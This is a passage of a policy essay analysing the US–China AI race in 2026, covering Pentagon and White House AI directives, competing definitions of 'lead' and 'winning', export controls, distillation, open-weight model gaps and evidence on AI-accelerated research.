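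Karp and Zamiska also write that the atomic age is ending and that "a new era of deterrence built on A.I." will follow. Prometheus Root's *The Technological Republic*, which quotes the line, objects that the propositions in Palantir's summary are aphorisms, not arguments. The criticism is fair here, since software that finds targets faster mostly deters by denial, while nuclear weapons deter by punishment, and nuclear powers are not giving up their weapons for AI. But Karp's case for military AI doesn't depend on this claim. If AI already helps an army find targets or plan a campaign, the army has a reason to use it whether or not it replaces nuclear weapons.

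The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, put a similar view into practice that January. In a memorandum on "Military AI Dominance", Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wrote that they already led their adversaries in integrating AI, and he set up seven projects to extend the lead:

- Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
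- Agent Network develops AI agents to support decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- Ender's Foundry improves simulations of combat.
- Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant would replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure". Hegseth doesn't explain what that means in practice.
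- GenAI.mil gives leading American models to three million military and civilian staff.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

All this relies on AI that companies already sell. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he treats slow procedures as an enemy. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in law, and his list of possible "blockers" includes testing and evaluation. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he doesn't estimate either risk. Alignment is how closely an AI system follows the goals people intend for it. Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that developers can slow down without falling behind, whereas Hegseth wants to go faster even with a lead.

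The White House's Action Plan was more cautious on this point. It acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake, and it called for research on the problem. It also asked for regular assessments of how far American and rival forces had adopted AI. The measures that Hegseth lists cover speed, usage and effect on missions, but none compares the United States with China, so a department could score well on all of them while the American lead was shrinking.

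Hegseth also told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers could not impose stricter limits. In April the Department of the Air Force announced similar strategies in *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, promising "decisive decision advantage over near-peer adversaries".

Two directives followed in June 2026. The first, an executive order, created a framework for assessing frontier models, as DeCesare explains in *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (2026). Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, according to Edwards in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026), and has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation,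 assurance and accountability.

The June memorandum puts more weight on reliability than Hegseth did. Agencies must ensure that their systems are "robust, steerable, controllable", and that no company can disable or alter a system the forces depend on without prior approval, as Gokmen reports in *Trump signs 'historic directive' on AI in National Security Enterprise* (2026). Dominance is still the aim, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* places the memorandum within a broader agenda of maintaining America's technological dominance over China.

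Then, on 29 September, Trump ordered the term "Artificial Intelligence" replaced. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order under the heading of an "Era of Super Intelligence". Robles reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the administration presented an accord with the industry the same day, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The new name makes the argument harder to follow. Aschenbrenner's claims about military dominance concern machines far beyond human ability. If officials use the same term for the chatbots on GenAI.mil, readers can't tell which kind of system the government expects to win wars.

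### Six possible strategies

Mazarr and Agachi published their RAND study four months after the Action Plan. Mazarr and Agachi call the plan a wide-ranging outline of short- and medium-term steps, but think the country still needs a comprehensive national strategy. They describe six archetypes, each with a different priority. ChatGPT's summary of the study, in Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, gives them roughly as follows:

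1. Keep the lead in frontier models, chips and compute. The spread of open models could erode it.
2. Speed up diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first working version into everyday use. Slow institutions and displaced workers could hold this back.
3. Make America the hub of the world's AI networks. Other countries may resent their dependence, and China can subsidise alternatives.
4. Make AI safe at home. This could slow innovation while other countries ignore American norms.
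5. Make sure that ordinary Americans benefit. Inequality and distrust could defeat the effort.
6. Share the benefits with the world. China might still win more partners in poorer countries.

As summarised here, none of the six has military superiority or political change in China as its main goal. Aschenbrenner fits the first best, and the fourth is one of his reasons for wanting a lead. His case depends little on diffusion, because he thinks the first superintelligences might be decisive before their owners had deployed them widely. Altman combined the first and third in 2024, and his 2026 forum moves towards the sixth. The Action Plan draws mainly on the first three and adds some measures for workers. Karp and Hegseth want a military version of the second.

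| | Stated goal | AI assumed | Chips and models abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Military superiority, then a deal on safety and nonproliferation | Superintelligence, soon | Keep chips from China and build data centres in the United States |
| Altman, 2024 | Democratic leadership in AI | Steadily more capable AI | Build with allies, under clear trade rules |
| Altman, 2026 | Common standards under American leadership | Steadily more capable AI | Access for those who follow the rules |
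| Karp and Zamiska | Deterrence and national purpose | Military software and AI weapons | Not central to the argument |
| Action Plan | Economic and military leadership | Any AI with a market | Sell to allies, deny to adversaries |
| Hegseth's strategy | Military superiority | The latest commercial models | Not covered |

Much of the disagreement is about how long the contest will last. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* criticises national security circles for imagining a sprint to artificial general intelligence, and expects a marathon to get AI widely adopted. War on the Rocks adds a third camp, the sceptics, and judges that preparing for a marathon leaves the most room to hedge. Aschenbrenner clearly expects a sprint. The White House uses similar language, but much of its plan concerns power grids, factories and training electricians, which would bring benefits over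 many years.

Neither the Action Plan nor Hegseth's strategy has a programme for political change in China. The closest the Action Plan comes is instructing the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Publishing the results might deter some foreign customers from using those models, but it would not weaken the Party's control of China.

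## What do "lead", "dominance" and "winning" mean?

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the White House both want the United States to win the AI race, but they define winning differently, and a country could meet either definition without meeting the other. Aschenbrenner would expect the winner to be able to destroy China's armed forces, including its nuclear weapons. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, defined winning by market share. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, quotes him as saying that America is winning if 80 percent of the world uses its technology and losing if 80 percent uses China's.

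Five questions help separate these meanings: ahead in what, of whom, by how much, for how long, and for what purpose? The table applies them to six of the terms used by advocates and strategists. A dash means the people who use the term give no clear answer.

| Term | In what? | Of whom? | By how much? | For how long? | To do what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dominance" (White House, 2025) | The whole AI industry | Every other country | – | – | Set global standards, gain economic and military benefits |
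| "Robust military superiority" (Amodei, 2024) | Military power | The coalition's adversaries | – | – | Make adversaries give up "competing" |
| "Commanding lead" (Anthropic, 2026) | Models, adoption and sales abroad | China | 12 to 24 months in models | – | Set norms, deter aggression, bargain |
| "Decisive strategic advantage" (Bostrom, 2014) | Technology and other sources of power | Everyone | Enough to dominate the world | – | Whatever its holder wants |
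| "Containment" (Amodei, 2026) | AI and military power | Autocracies | – | – | Hold autocracies back, limit their use of AI for repression |
| "Winning" (Sacks) | Use of American technology | China | 80 percent of the world | – | – |

None of the proponents says how long the advantage has to last. A plan that requires two years of superiority is very different from one that requires permanent superiority, and Amodei has considered both.

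Bostrom's term is the most exact because he defines the advantage by what its holder could do with it, though he gives no figure in months. Whether AI could give any state that much power is a separate question. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that it could as an unstated premise of the case for racing, one that needs its own argument.

Amodei's "containment" has two aims. One is to stop an autocracy from expanding, which requires a coalition with enough force to defend other countries. The other is to limit what the autocracy does to its own citizens. This is compellence, because the coalition has to change behaviour inside the autocracy's borders, and it probably takes a much bigger advantage.

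Amodei mocked the case for selling chips to China, partly for describing America as winning "some general, unspecified economic battle". Sacks's market-share definition is at least measurable, unlike "robust military superiority". But in the line that Kahl and Mitre quote, Sacks doesn't explain what America could do with 80 percent of the market that it couldn't do with 50.

### How big a lead, and what for?

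Advocates who give numbers differ on how large the lead is or should be, and on what it would achieve. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra cites the smallest lead that is tied to a definite use. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, he puts the American lead at six to nine months and says this matters because of what the best models can do in cyberspace.

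| Lead | Who names it | What the lead should make possible |
|---|---|---|
| "Even just a temporary one" | Amodei, 2024 | Military superiority, and perhaps a lasting advantage |
| 2 months | Aschenbrenner | No room at all to slow down for safety |
| "Mere months" | Aschenbrenner | Possibly a decisive military advantage, if AI improves very suddenly |
| 6 to 9 months | Chhabra | Better cyber capabilities than China's for that long |
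| 12 to 24 months | Anthropic | Time to set norms, and leverage over Beijing |
| About 2 years | Aschenbrenner | Time to make superintelligence safe and stabilise relations with rivals |
| 1 to 3 years | Aschenbrenner | A victory as one-sided as the Gulf War |
| 3 years | Amodei, June 2026 | An overwhelming military advantage |

An argument for one row doesn't support the others. With six months' notice of a new hacking capability, American companies can repair much of their software before Chinese hackers have the same tool. That is a good reason to want a six-month lead, but not evidence that it would let the United States dictate terms to a nuclear power.

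Estimates of the current American lead over China in AI vary widely. In June 2026 President Trump told Axios that "we're beating China by a lot". The same month Sacks, who had left the White House, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That article also cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports assessments that open Chinese models are three to six months behind, and an estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI.

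Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. Test scores compare finished models, while people who think America is further ahead often point to chips and data centres. The scores also leave out models that laboratories haven't released. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good unreleased models.

Chhabra thinks the lead would be about 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's target range, if Chinese developers stopped distilling American models. If he is right, stopping distillation might achieve most of what the company wants from its whole programme, and supporters of tighter chip controls would have to argue that the controls are needed to keep the lead after that.

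A lead also shrinks when its holder uses it to slow down. If China kept working at the same pace, Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months and a 12-month lead to six. It would cut a lead of six to nine months to three at most, close to the two months that he considers no margin. A plan that includes both a pause and military superiority therefore requires a lead long enough for the two combined.

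### One sentence, three meanings

The sentence "democracies must win the AI race" could mean that democratic countries must have the best models, use AI more widely than China does, or be able to disarm a rival.

If "lead" means having the best models, the evidence would be tests that compare American and Chinese systems, and estimates of how long China needs to catch up. The policies would be the ones Anthropic favours, such as chip controls and measures against distillation. Someone making this case also has to show that being first matters. A commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations questions whether it would matter who reached AGI first if both countries got there within six months of each other, and how anyone would recognise the moment. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also considers that AGI might emerge gradually or out of sight, so a government might not know whether it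 had won. CNAS doesn't expect AGI to bring dominance automatically, since its owner would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence.

If winning means wider use, test scores matter much less than how many factories and government offices use AI, what they gain from it, and whose products they buy. Kahl and Mitre divide the contest into five races, and think the United States may be narrowly ahead in innovation but is in a weaker position in the other four. China, for example, leads the world in installing industrial robots. Kahl and Mitre recommend tax credits for automation, retraining for displaced workers, and public financing for digital infrastructure in poorer countries. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* likens this competition to a race between platforms, which can have several winners. On this view, Sacks can count limited chip sales to China as a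 step towards winning, although the same sales help China if winning means having the best models.

Wider use is also hard to count. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If a law firm in Brazil subscribes to Perplexity and chooses Kimi, it is using both American and Chinese technology, and it is unclear how to count the firm toward Sacks's 80 percent.

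Judging whether a country could disarm a rival requires a third kind of evidence, about submarines, missiles and sensors. In a paper on its website, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040 navies would have equipment that today's planners don't expect until much later. To judge whether that would expose China's submarines, an analyst would have to know how quickly submarine designers, who also have AI, could make them quieter, and no test of a chatbot will settle that. Policies for gaining the ability to disarm a rival would include military research and missile defence, and eventually a president would have to decide whether to use the advantage.

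This is the only one of the three meanings under which the race could end. The White House compares AI with the space race, but Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a military competition in AI has no finish line like the Moon landing. They argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening annihilation so credibly that the rival submits for good. If officials intend any of these, they want them to say so publicly. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, likewise criticises Washington for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor.

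Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, yet it ends the same paper by hoping that democracies will be "winning in 2028". The two positions are technically consistent, since a side can be winning a contest that never ends. But the effort to stay ahead would then never end either, and Anthropic's talk of a brief window in which to "lock in" a lead suggests that it would.

People can easily switch between meanings of these words without noticing. For example, a newspaper might report that American models are six months ahead on tests, and a politician might conclude that America would win a war. Competition with China is also used to support opposite policies. Senator Ted Cruz has cited it to argue against European-style regulation of AI companies, while Amodei wants both tighter chip controls and mandatory safety tests. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*,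 Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes the temptation to invoke China: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

The term "democracies" is also unclear. The best models belong to a few American companies. Wider use depends on customers and partners, including the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. A decision to disarm China would belong to the American president. The magazine Current Affairs attacks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while he supplies AI to a government that, in its words, "just invaded one sovereign country" and was trying to starve another into submission. Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He lists democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, and he writes that safeguards are already eroding in some of them. He doesn't say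 which ones, though it would matter a good deal to his argument if they included the country he expects to lead the coalition.

### What happens after winning?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern, an independent writer well known in the AI safety community, asks what the United States would do if it built AGI a year, or at most two, before China. Gwern expects China's leaders to realise their mistake, declare an emergency and start a crash programme, knowing that AGI can be built. America would have about a year to act. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, seek the United Nations' approval for a ban on rival AGIs and for air strikes on the Chinese mainland, share or license its AGI to buy China off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast growth. Gwern wants advocates to say which of these they have in mind, and why they think a real government would do it instead of something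 easier.

Gwern's precedent is the atomic bomb. He argues that once the Manhattan Project's leaders knew that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, they should have asked what would come next. America got the bomb, and other countries then wanted one. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an immediate nuclear attack on Moscow. Gwern says this plan could, at least in theory, have preserved America's nuclear monopoly, but was never going to happen.

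The clearest answer is the deal Aschenbrenner would offer China once America was sure to win. He expects China to accept because it will have no other option, but he doesn't say what America should do if China refuses. The government would then have to return to Gwern's list with less time left.

Anthropic's answer is less definite. In the better of its two scenarios, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic hopes that democracies will have used the time well, but it doesn't describe an agreement that China would want to keep after catching up. If the lead keeps growing, such an agreement may never be needed, but then the plan depends on the lead being permanent.

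The winner could also discover that its next model is too dangerous to build. It would then need to ask China to stop as well, after spending years trying to get ahead of the Chinese government.

In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) name two conditions for enjoying the benefits of AI. People must be able to live alongside AI systems while keeping meaningful control over their own affairs, and competing states must have a security arrangement stable enough to let them build such a world. On this view, a lead is useful if it helps bring about those conditions and harmful if it hinders them.

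"Meaningful" and "stable enough" are not precise either. But neither condition requires anyone to lose, which may be why the paper found readers in China. Yuan Luming, a research assistant at a governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, introduced a Chinese version of it. For Yuan (2026), the most striking point in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* is that America and China both want to avoid futures in which they no longer control their own course. That common interest would be hard to build on if Washington also used AI to "disrupt and degrade" the Chinese government from inside, as Amodei proposes for autocracies in general.

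### Are there only two futures?

Ding's main complaint is that Anthropic's paper offers a false choice: either America follows the company's advice and democracies lead, or authoritarian AI prevails. He compares this to religious dogma. He also thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression becoming entrenched around the world. In his view, Anthropic is repeating, in reverse, the old mistake of assuming that the internet would spread democracy.

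He says that other scenarios are more likely but doesn't write them out. Some can be built from the four fronts of competition that Anthropic names: the quality of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI changes its economy. If each front can go well or badly, there are 16 combinations, and the paper describes two. Many of the others are improbable, because better models also sell better. But America could have a two-year lead in models and adopt them so slowly that the lead did little good. It could also be only a few months ahead but adopt AI faster than China, in which case it might be fairly secure without tighter export controls. Or it could have the best models but also mass unemployment that its politicians couldn't handle, which would be a failure of resilience, the front that Anthropic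 mentions but chooses not to discuss.

The company can reply that it called its scenarios hypothetical and meant them as illustrations. A reader of Ding's newsletter gave a stronger defence, arguing that Ding hardly considers recursive self-improvement. If AI soon builds better AI, small differences could grow quickly and intermediate futures might not last.

That is a fair criticism of Ding, but it doesn't fully justify the two scenarios. American models are still a few months ahead in the worse scenario, so by the same logic America's lead should grow there too. Anthropic avoids this conclusion by assuming that China keeps copying American models and using American chips. The outcome then depends on how well copying works when progress is fast, and it could fall at many points between the two scenarios.

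### What uncertainty excuses

Nobody can write an exact strategy for a technology that doesn't exist yet, and Amodei doesn't claim to. He warns in his January essay that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines. He can't know when powerful AI will arrive or how many months of lead would offset a given number of missiles. Ding mocks him for expecting powerful AI in 2026 or 2027 and then, as Anthropic's chief executive, publishing a paper about 2028. But a forecast that slips by a year or so is still reasonable by the standards of the subject, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

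Advocates choose what the lead is for, so uncertainty about technology doesn't excuse leaving the goal open. They can say today whether they want to deter China from attacking Taiwan, stop it from building superintelligence, or end one-party rule, and which of these goals they would give up if the lead turned out to be small.

Forecasts can also be conditional. The essay that Kritik Bakış republished suggests testing any AI strategy with three questions: whether progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Strategists who don't know the answers can still plan for each case. If copying is easy, for instance, spending on adoption will probably do more good than spending on staying two years ahead. If AI takes a decade to affect national power, as Ding thinks likely, chip controls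 look worse, because China has time to build its own supply.

CNAS considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to build it, one has it, and both have it. Some of its recommendations are uncomfortably specific. It wants the government to run an exercise on when and how America might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first.

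Another defence of vagueness is that a state may gain by keeping its rival guessing. For decades the United States has mostly avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan, partly so that China can't count on America staying out. But China knows which action might bring America into that war, and can avoid it. Beijing can't tell from "give up competing" or "favorable terms" what it should avoid doing. A cautious Chinese planner who reads those phrases has to consider that America may want the power to disarm China, whatever the writer meant.

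## Can one side keep a lead in AI?

American developers have the best AI models, but Chinese developers have stayed within months of them through four years of export controls. Predicting that the United States will pull further ahead therefore requires a reason to think the next few years will be different. The usual argument is that an advantage in chips will help American developers build AI that improves itself.

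### What an advantage in chips is worth

Advocates expect an advantage in compute to grow, because developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Anthropic concludes that clever algorithms can't make up for a shortage of chips.

Anthropic gives two measures of the American advantage. The first is a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic credits this to "an analysis" of both companies' product plans, apparently one that Chris McGuire published at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. The second, from "one study" that Anthropic doesn't name, is that America will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls.

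These are forecasts, and they measure different things. At 4 percent, Nvidia out-produces Huawei 25 to 1, a much wider gap than 11 to 1. But Chinese developers also use chips from other Chinese firms and foreign chips they already own, and Nvidia sells to many countries besides the United States. The comparison with Nvidia also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Even an 11-to-1 advantage wouldn't stop a Chinese company from training a very good model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures from the company's chief science officer. Roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, could do that many calculations in three months. At about $300,000 for a server with eight of these chips, the $2.5 billion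 worth of servers in the Supermicro smuggling case would hold perhaps 60,000. So the controls probably can't prevent any particular training run. They can limit how many experiments a developer runs beforehand and how many customers it can serve afterwards, and Anthropic's argument about compounding depends on the experiments.

### How a rival catches up

The Supermicro charges are the most concrete evidence of smuggling. Anthropic also cites American officials and press reports for the claim that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

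Renting chips in South-East Asia was easier because it was legal, and according to the Financial Times both Alibaba and ByteDance did so for their flagship models. The effects of Washington's restrictions on the practice suggest that it mattered. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Bloomberg found data centres in the region with spare capacity.

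Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves laboratories from producing their own training data. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI, doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books. Anthropic's complaint may be hypocritical, but that doesn't affect how much distillation helps.

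Distillation mostly lets a follower keep up. It can't easily take the follower past the model it copies, and it can't start until the leader gives customers access to that model. American companies can therefore limit distillation without new laws, and they have begun to by hiding more of their models' reasoning. Anthropic also announced stronger defences in October. Tom's Hardware cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek is now struggling with these measures.

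Published research is the oldest route and the hardest to close. Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an open paper in 2017, and DeepSeek published the method it used to train R1. Open-weight models give away less than people often assume, because developers usually release the finished model but keep the training data and code, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains. American open models also currently offer Chinese developers little they don't already have, because the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best American one is about three months behind it.

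Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be the quickest route. A thief would have the leader's model within a day but would not know how to build the next one, and would still need chips to run the stolen model at scale. This route also has the least public evidence. In the best-known espionage case, prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding in 2024 with taking designs for chips and data-centre software, not weights. Aschenbrenner's warning that Chinese spies could easily rob American laboratories may be right, but it is a judgement about the laboratories' security, not a record of thefts.

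### American policy in December 2026

Export controls still keep the best American chips out of China, though since January the US government has allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's older H200. In the autumn, after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with the Singapore company Megaspeed, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres lending computing capacity to Chinese companies.

The US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad, after making it easier for them to buy some of those chips for use in China. This makes little sense as a way to limit China's total compute, but somewhat more if the government wants to choose which chips China gets and have American companies sell them openly.

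Policy on distillation is less settled. In late July, less than a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the White House stepped up its accusations and hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that 235 companies eventually signed an open letter that Nvidia's chief executive had published against restrictions on open models. OpenAI and Google signed a day late. By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

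### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Ding thinks the controls may speed up China's efforts to produce its own high-end chips and make its supply chains less vulnerable to future controls. The worry about chips matters more the longer AI takes to change national power, since a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2035 would come too late to affect a contest decided by 2028. Ding also expects the controls to undermine cooperation on safety.

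Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls and still can't make enough good ones. Chinese firms lack extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, and can't mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

Chinese developers are using more Chinese chips. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's, and AI Central reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, without any Nvidia hardware. But Zhipu also reportedly postponed releases when advanced chips became scarce. It seems that Huawei's chips are good enough to train a competitive model, but that there aren't enough of them. The export controls give Huawei more customers, but they also deny China the machines it would need to make enough chips for them.

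Huawei's share can fall without its output falling, though. If Nvidia doubled its production in 2027 while Huawei's stayed the same, Huawei's share would drop from 4 percent to 2. Ding worries about what China will eventually be able to make, but Anthropic's figures stop at 2027.

Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. If he is right, withholding chips speeds up that push less than Ding fears, and selling them does less to keep China dependent, which is David Sacks's main reason for allowing sales.

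### How far behind is China?

The most recent careful estimate puts the best open-weight model about three months behind proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high as the best open-weight model on the same index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

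Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* smooths out that sawtooth by averaging a similar comparison over every day from January to late May 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Mozilla instead compares models by the length of task they can complete 50% of the time.

| Source | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 93 days | Best open-weight and best proprietary models, 3 December 2026 |
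| Epoch AI | 4 months | The same, averaged over January to May 2026 |
| Mozilla | 4.4 months | Length of tasks that open and closed models can do, September 2026 |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | 6 to 7 months | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 months | A forecast, if Chinese developers find distillation harder |

The first three rows compare open models with closed ones, which only approximates a comparison of China with America. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models proprietary, and the open-model results would not include those. Raschka notes that developers may also have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

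Another problem with his method is that it measures how long ago American models reached Kimi's level, whereas a lead is the time China would need to match what America has now. On 3 December the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, about 30 points above Kimi. American developers took three months to gain those points, but a Chinese developer with fewer chips might need longer.

The size of the measured gap depends on the choice of test about as much as on the method. *How far behind are open models?* covered 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

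It is hard to say whether the gap is growing. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If those rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that the open models most people can run are considerably weaker. In November Tom's Hardware drew the opposite conclusion from the Intelligence Index, another popular ranking, where Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi 47. In September the best open model had trailed by only three points. But the index had changed its tests in between, adding some on which Chinese models do worse. Raschka avoided this problem by choosing an index with a common scale, on which Moonshot's lag at release shrank from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for its successor.

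None of these figures is close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

### When would a small lead grow?

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, is the main reason to think that a lead of a few months could become decisive. But this speedup doesn't by itself make the lead any longer.

Suppose that after *t* months the leader's AI is 12 / (12 − *t*) times as capable as it was at the start. Its ability doubles in six months, doubles again in the next three, and again in six weeks. A rival follows exactly the same path three months behind. After nine months the leader stands at 4 and the rival at 2. Some ten weeks later the leader stands at 16 and the rival at 3.2. Yet the rival still reaches 16 three months after the leader did. The lead is as long as ever, but far more valuable while it lasts, and the question becomes what the leader can do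 with three months. (The formula gives infinite ability after a year, so in practice something would have to slow the process down.)

The lead itself grows only if the rival takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress. A shortage of chips could slow the rival down. If the speed of research rose with the square root of compute, a country with one-eleventh as much compute would need 40 months to do what the leader did in 12. The square root is only an illustration, but the measured gap is so much smaller that either copying makes up most of the difference or compute matters less than Anthropic believes. Copying might also stop working, because a rival can't distil the leader's best models if the company uses them for its own research and doesn't sell access to them.

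Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a laboratory doubles its research effort. If its AI becomes more than twice as productive, that AI supplies more than another doubling of effort, and each round is quicker than the last. If the gain is less than double, each round takes longer and the acceleration fades. The gap in ability between the leader and a rival that stays three months behind would then shrink. METR's *Notes* describe a paper by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham that models whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Research also requires experiments, which need chips, and better software can multiply researchers but not chips. A chip shortage would slow everyone, but it would slow the side with fewer chips more.

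The best direct evidence comes from METR, which Anthropic gave unusual access to investigate the company. METR found that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It judged that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no strong diminishing returns so far. But the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether the acceleration can continue.

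Other results are less dramatic. METR also asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very efficient. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent on budgets of up to $10,000, although much stronger models have appeared since. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI's ability to do real research tasks, which are messier than benchmarks, is growing more slowly than forecasters predicted.

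Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, tested on OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

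This is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has sped up, but weaker evidence of self-improvement. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI has made real contributions to the design of the company's newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of human research all at once. That would make the earlier line unusually flat as well as the later one steep. It would also make the speed-up a one-time gain, rather than one that continues as it would with self-improvement.

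The loss figures are even less useful for measuring the gap with China, because all 13 models are OpenAI's. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft has since tested one of its own models on the same data and scored 0.819, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Chinese developer could make the same comparison if OpenAI shared the test with it.

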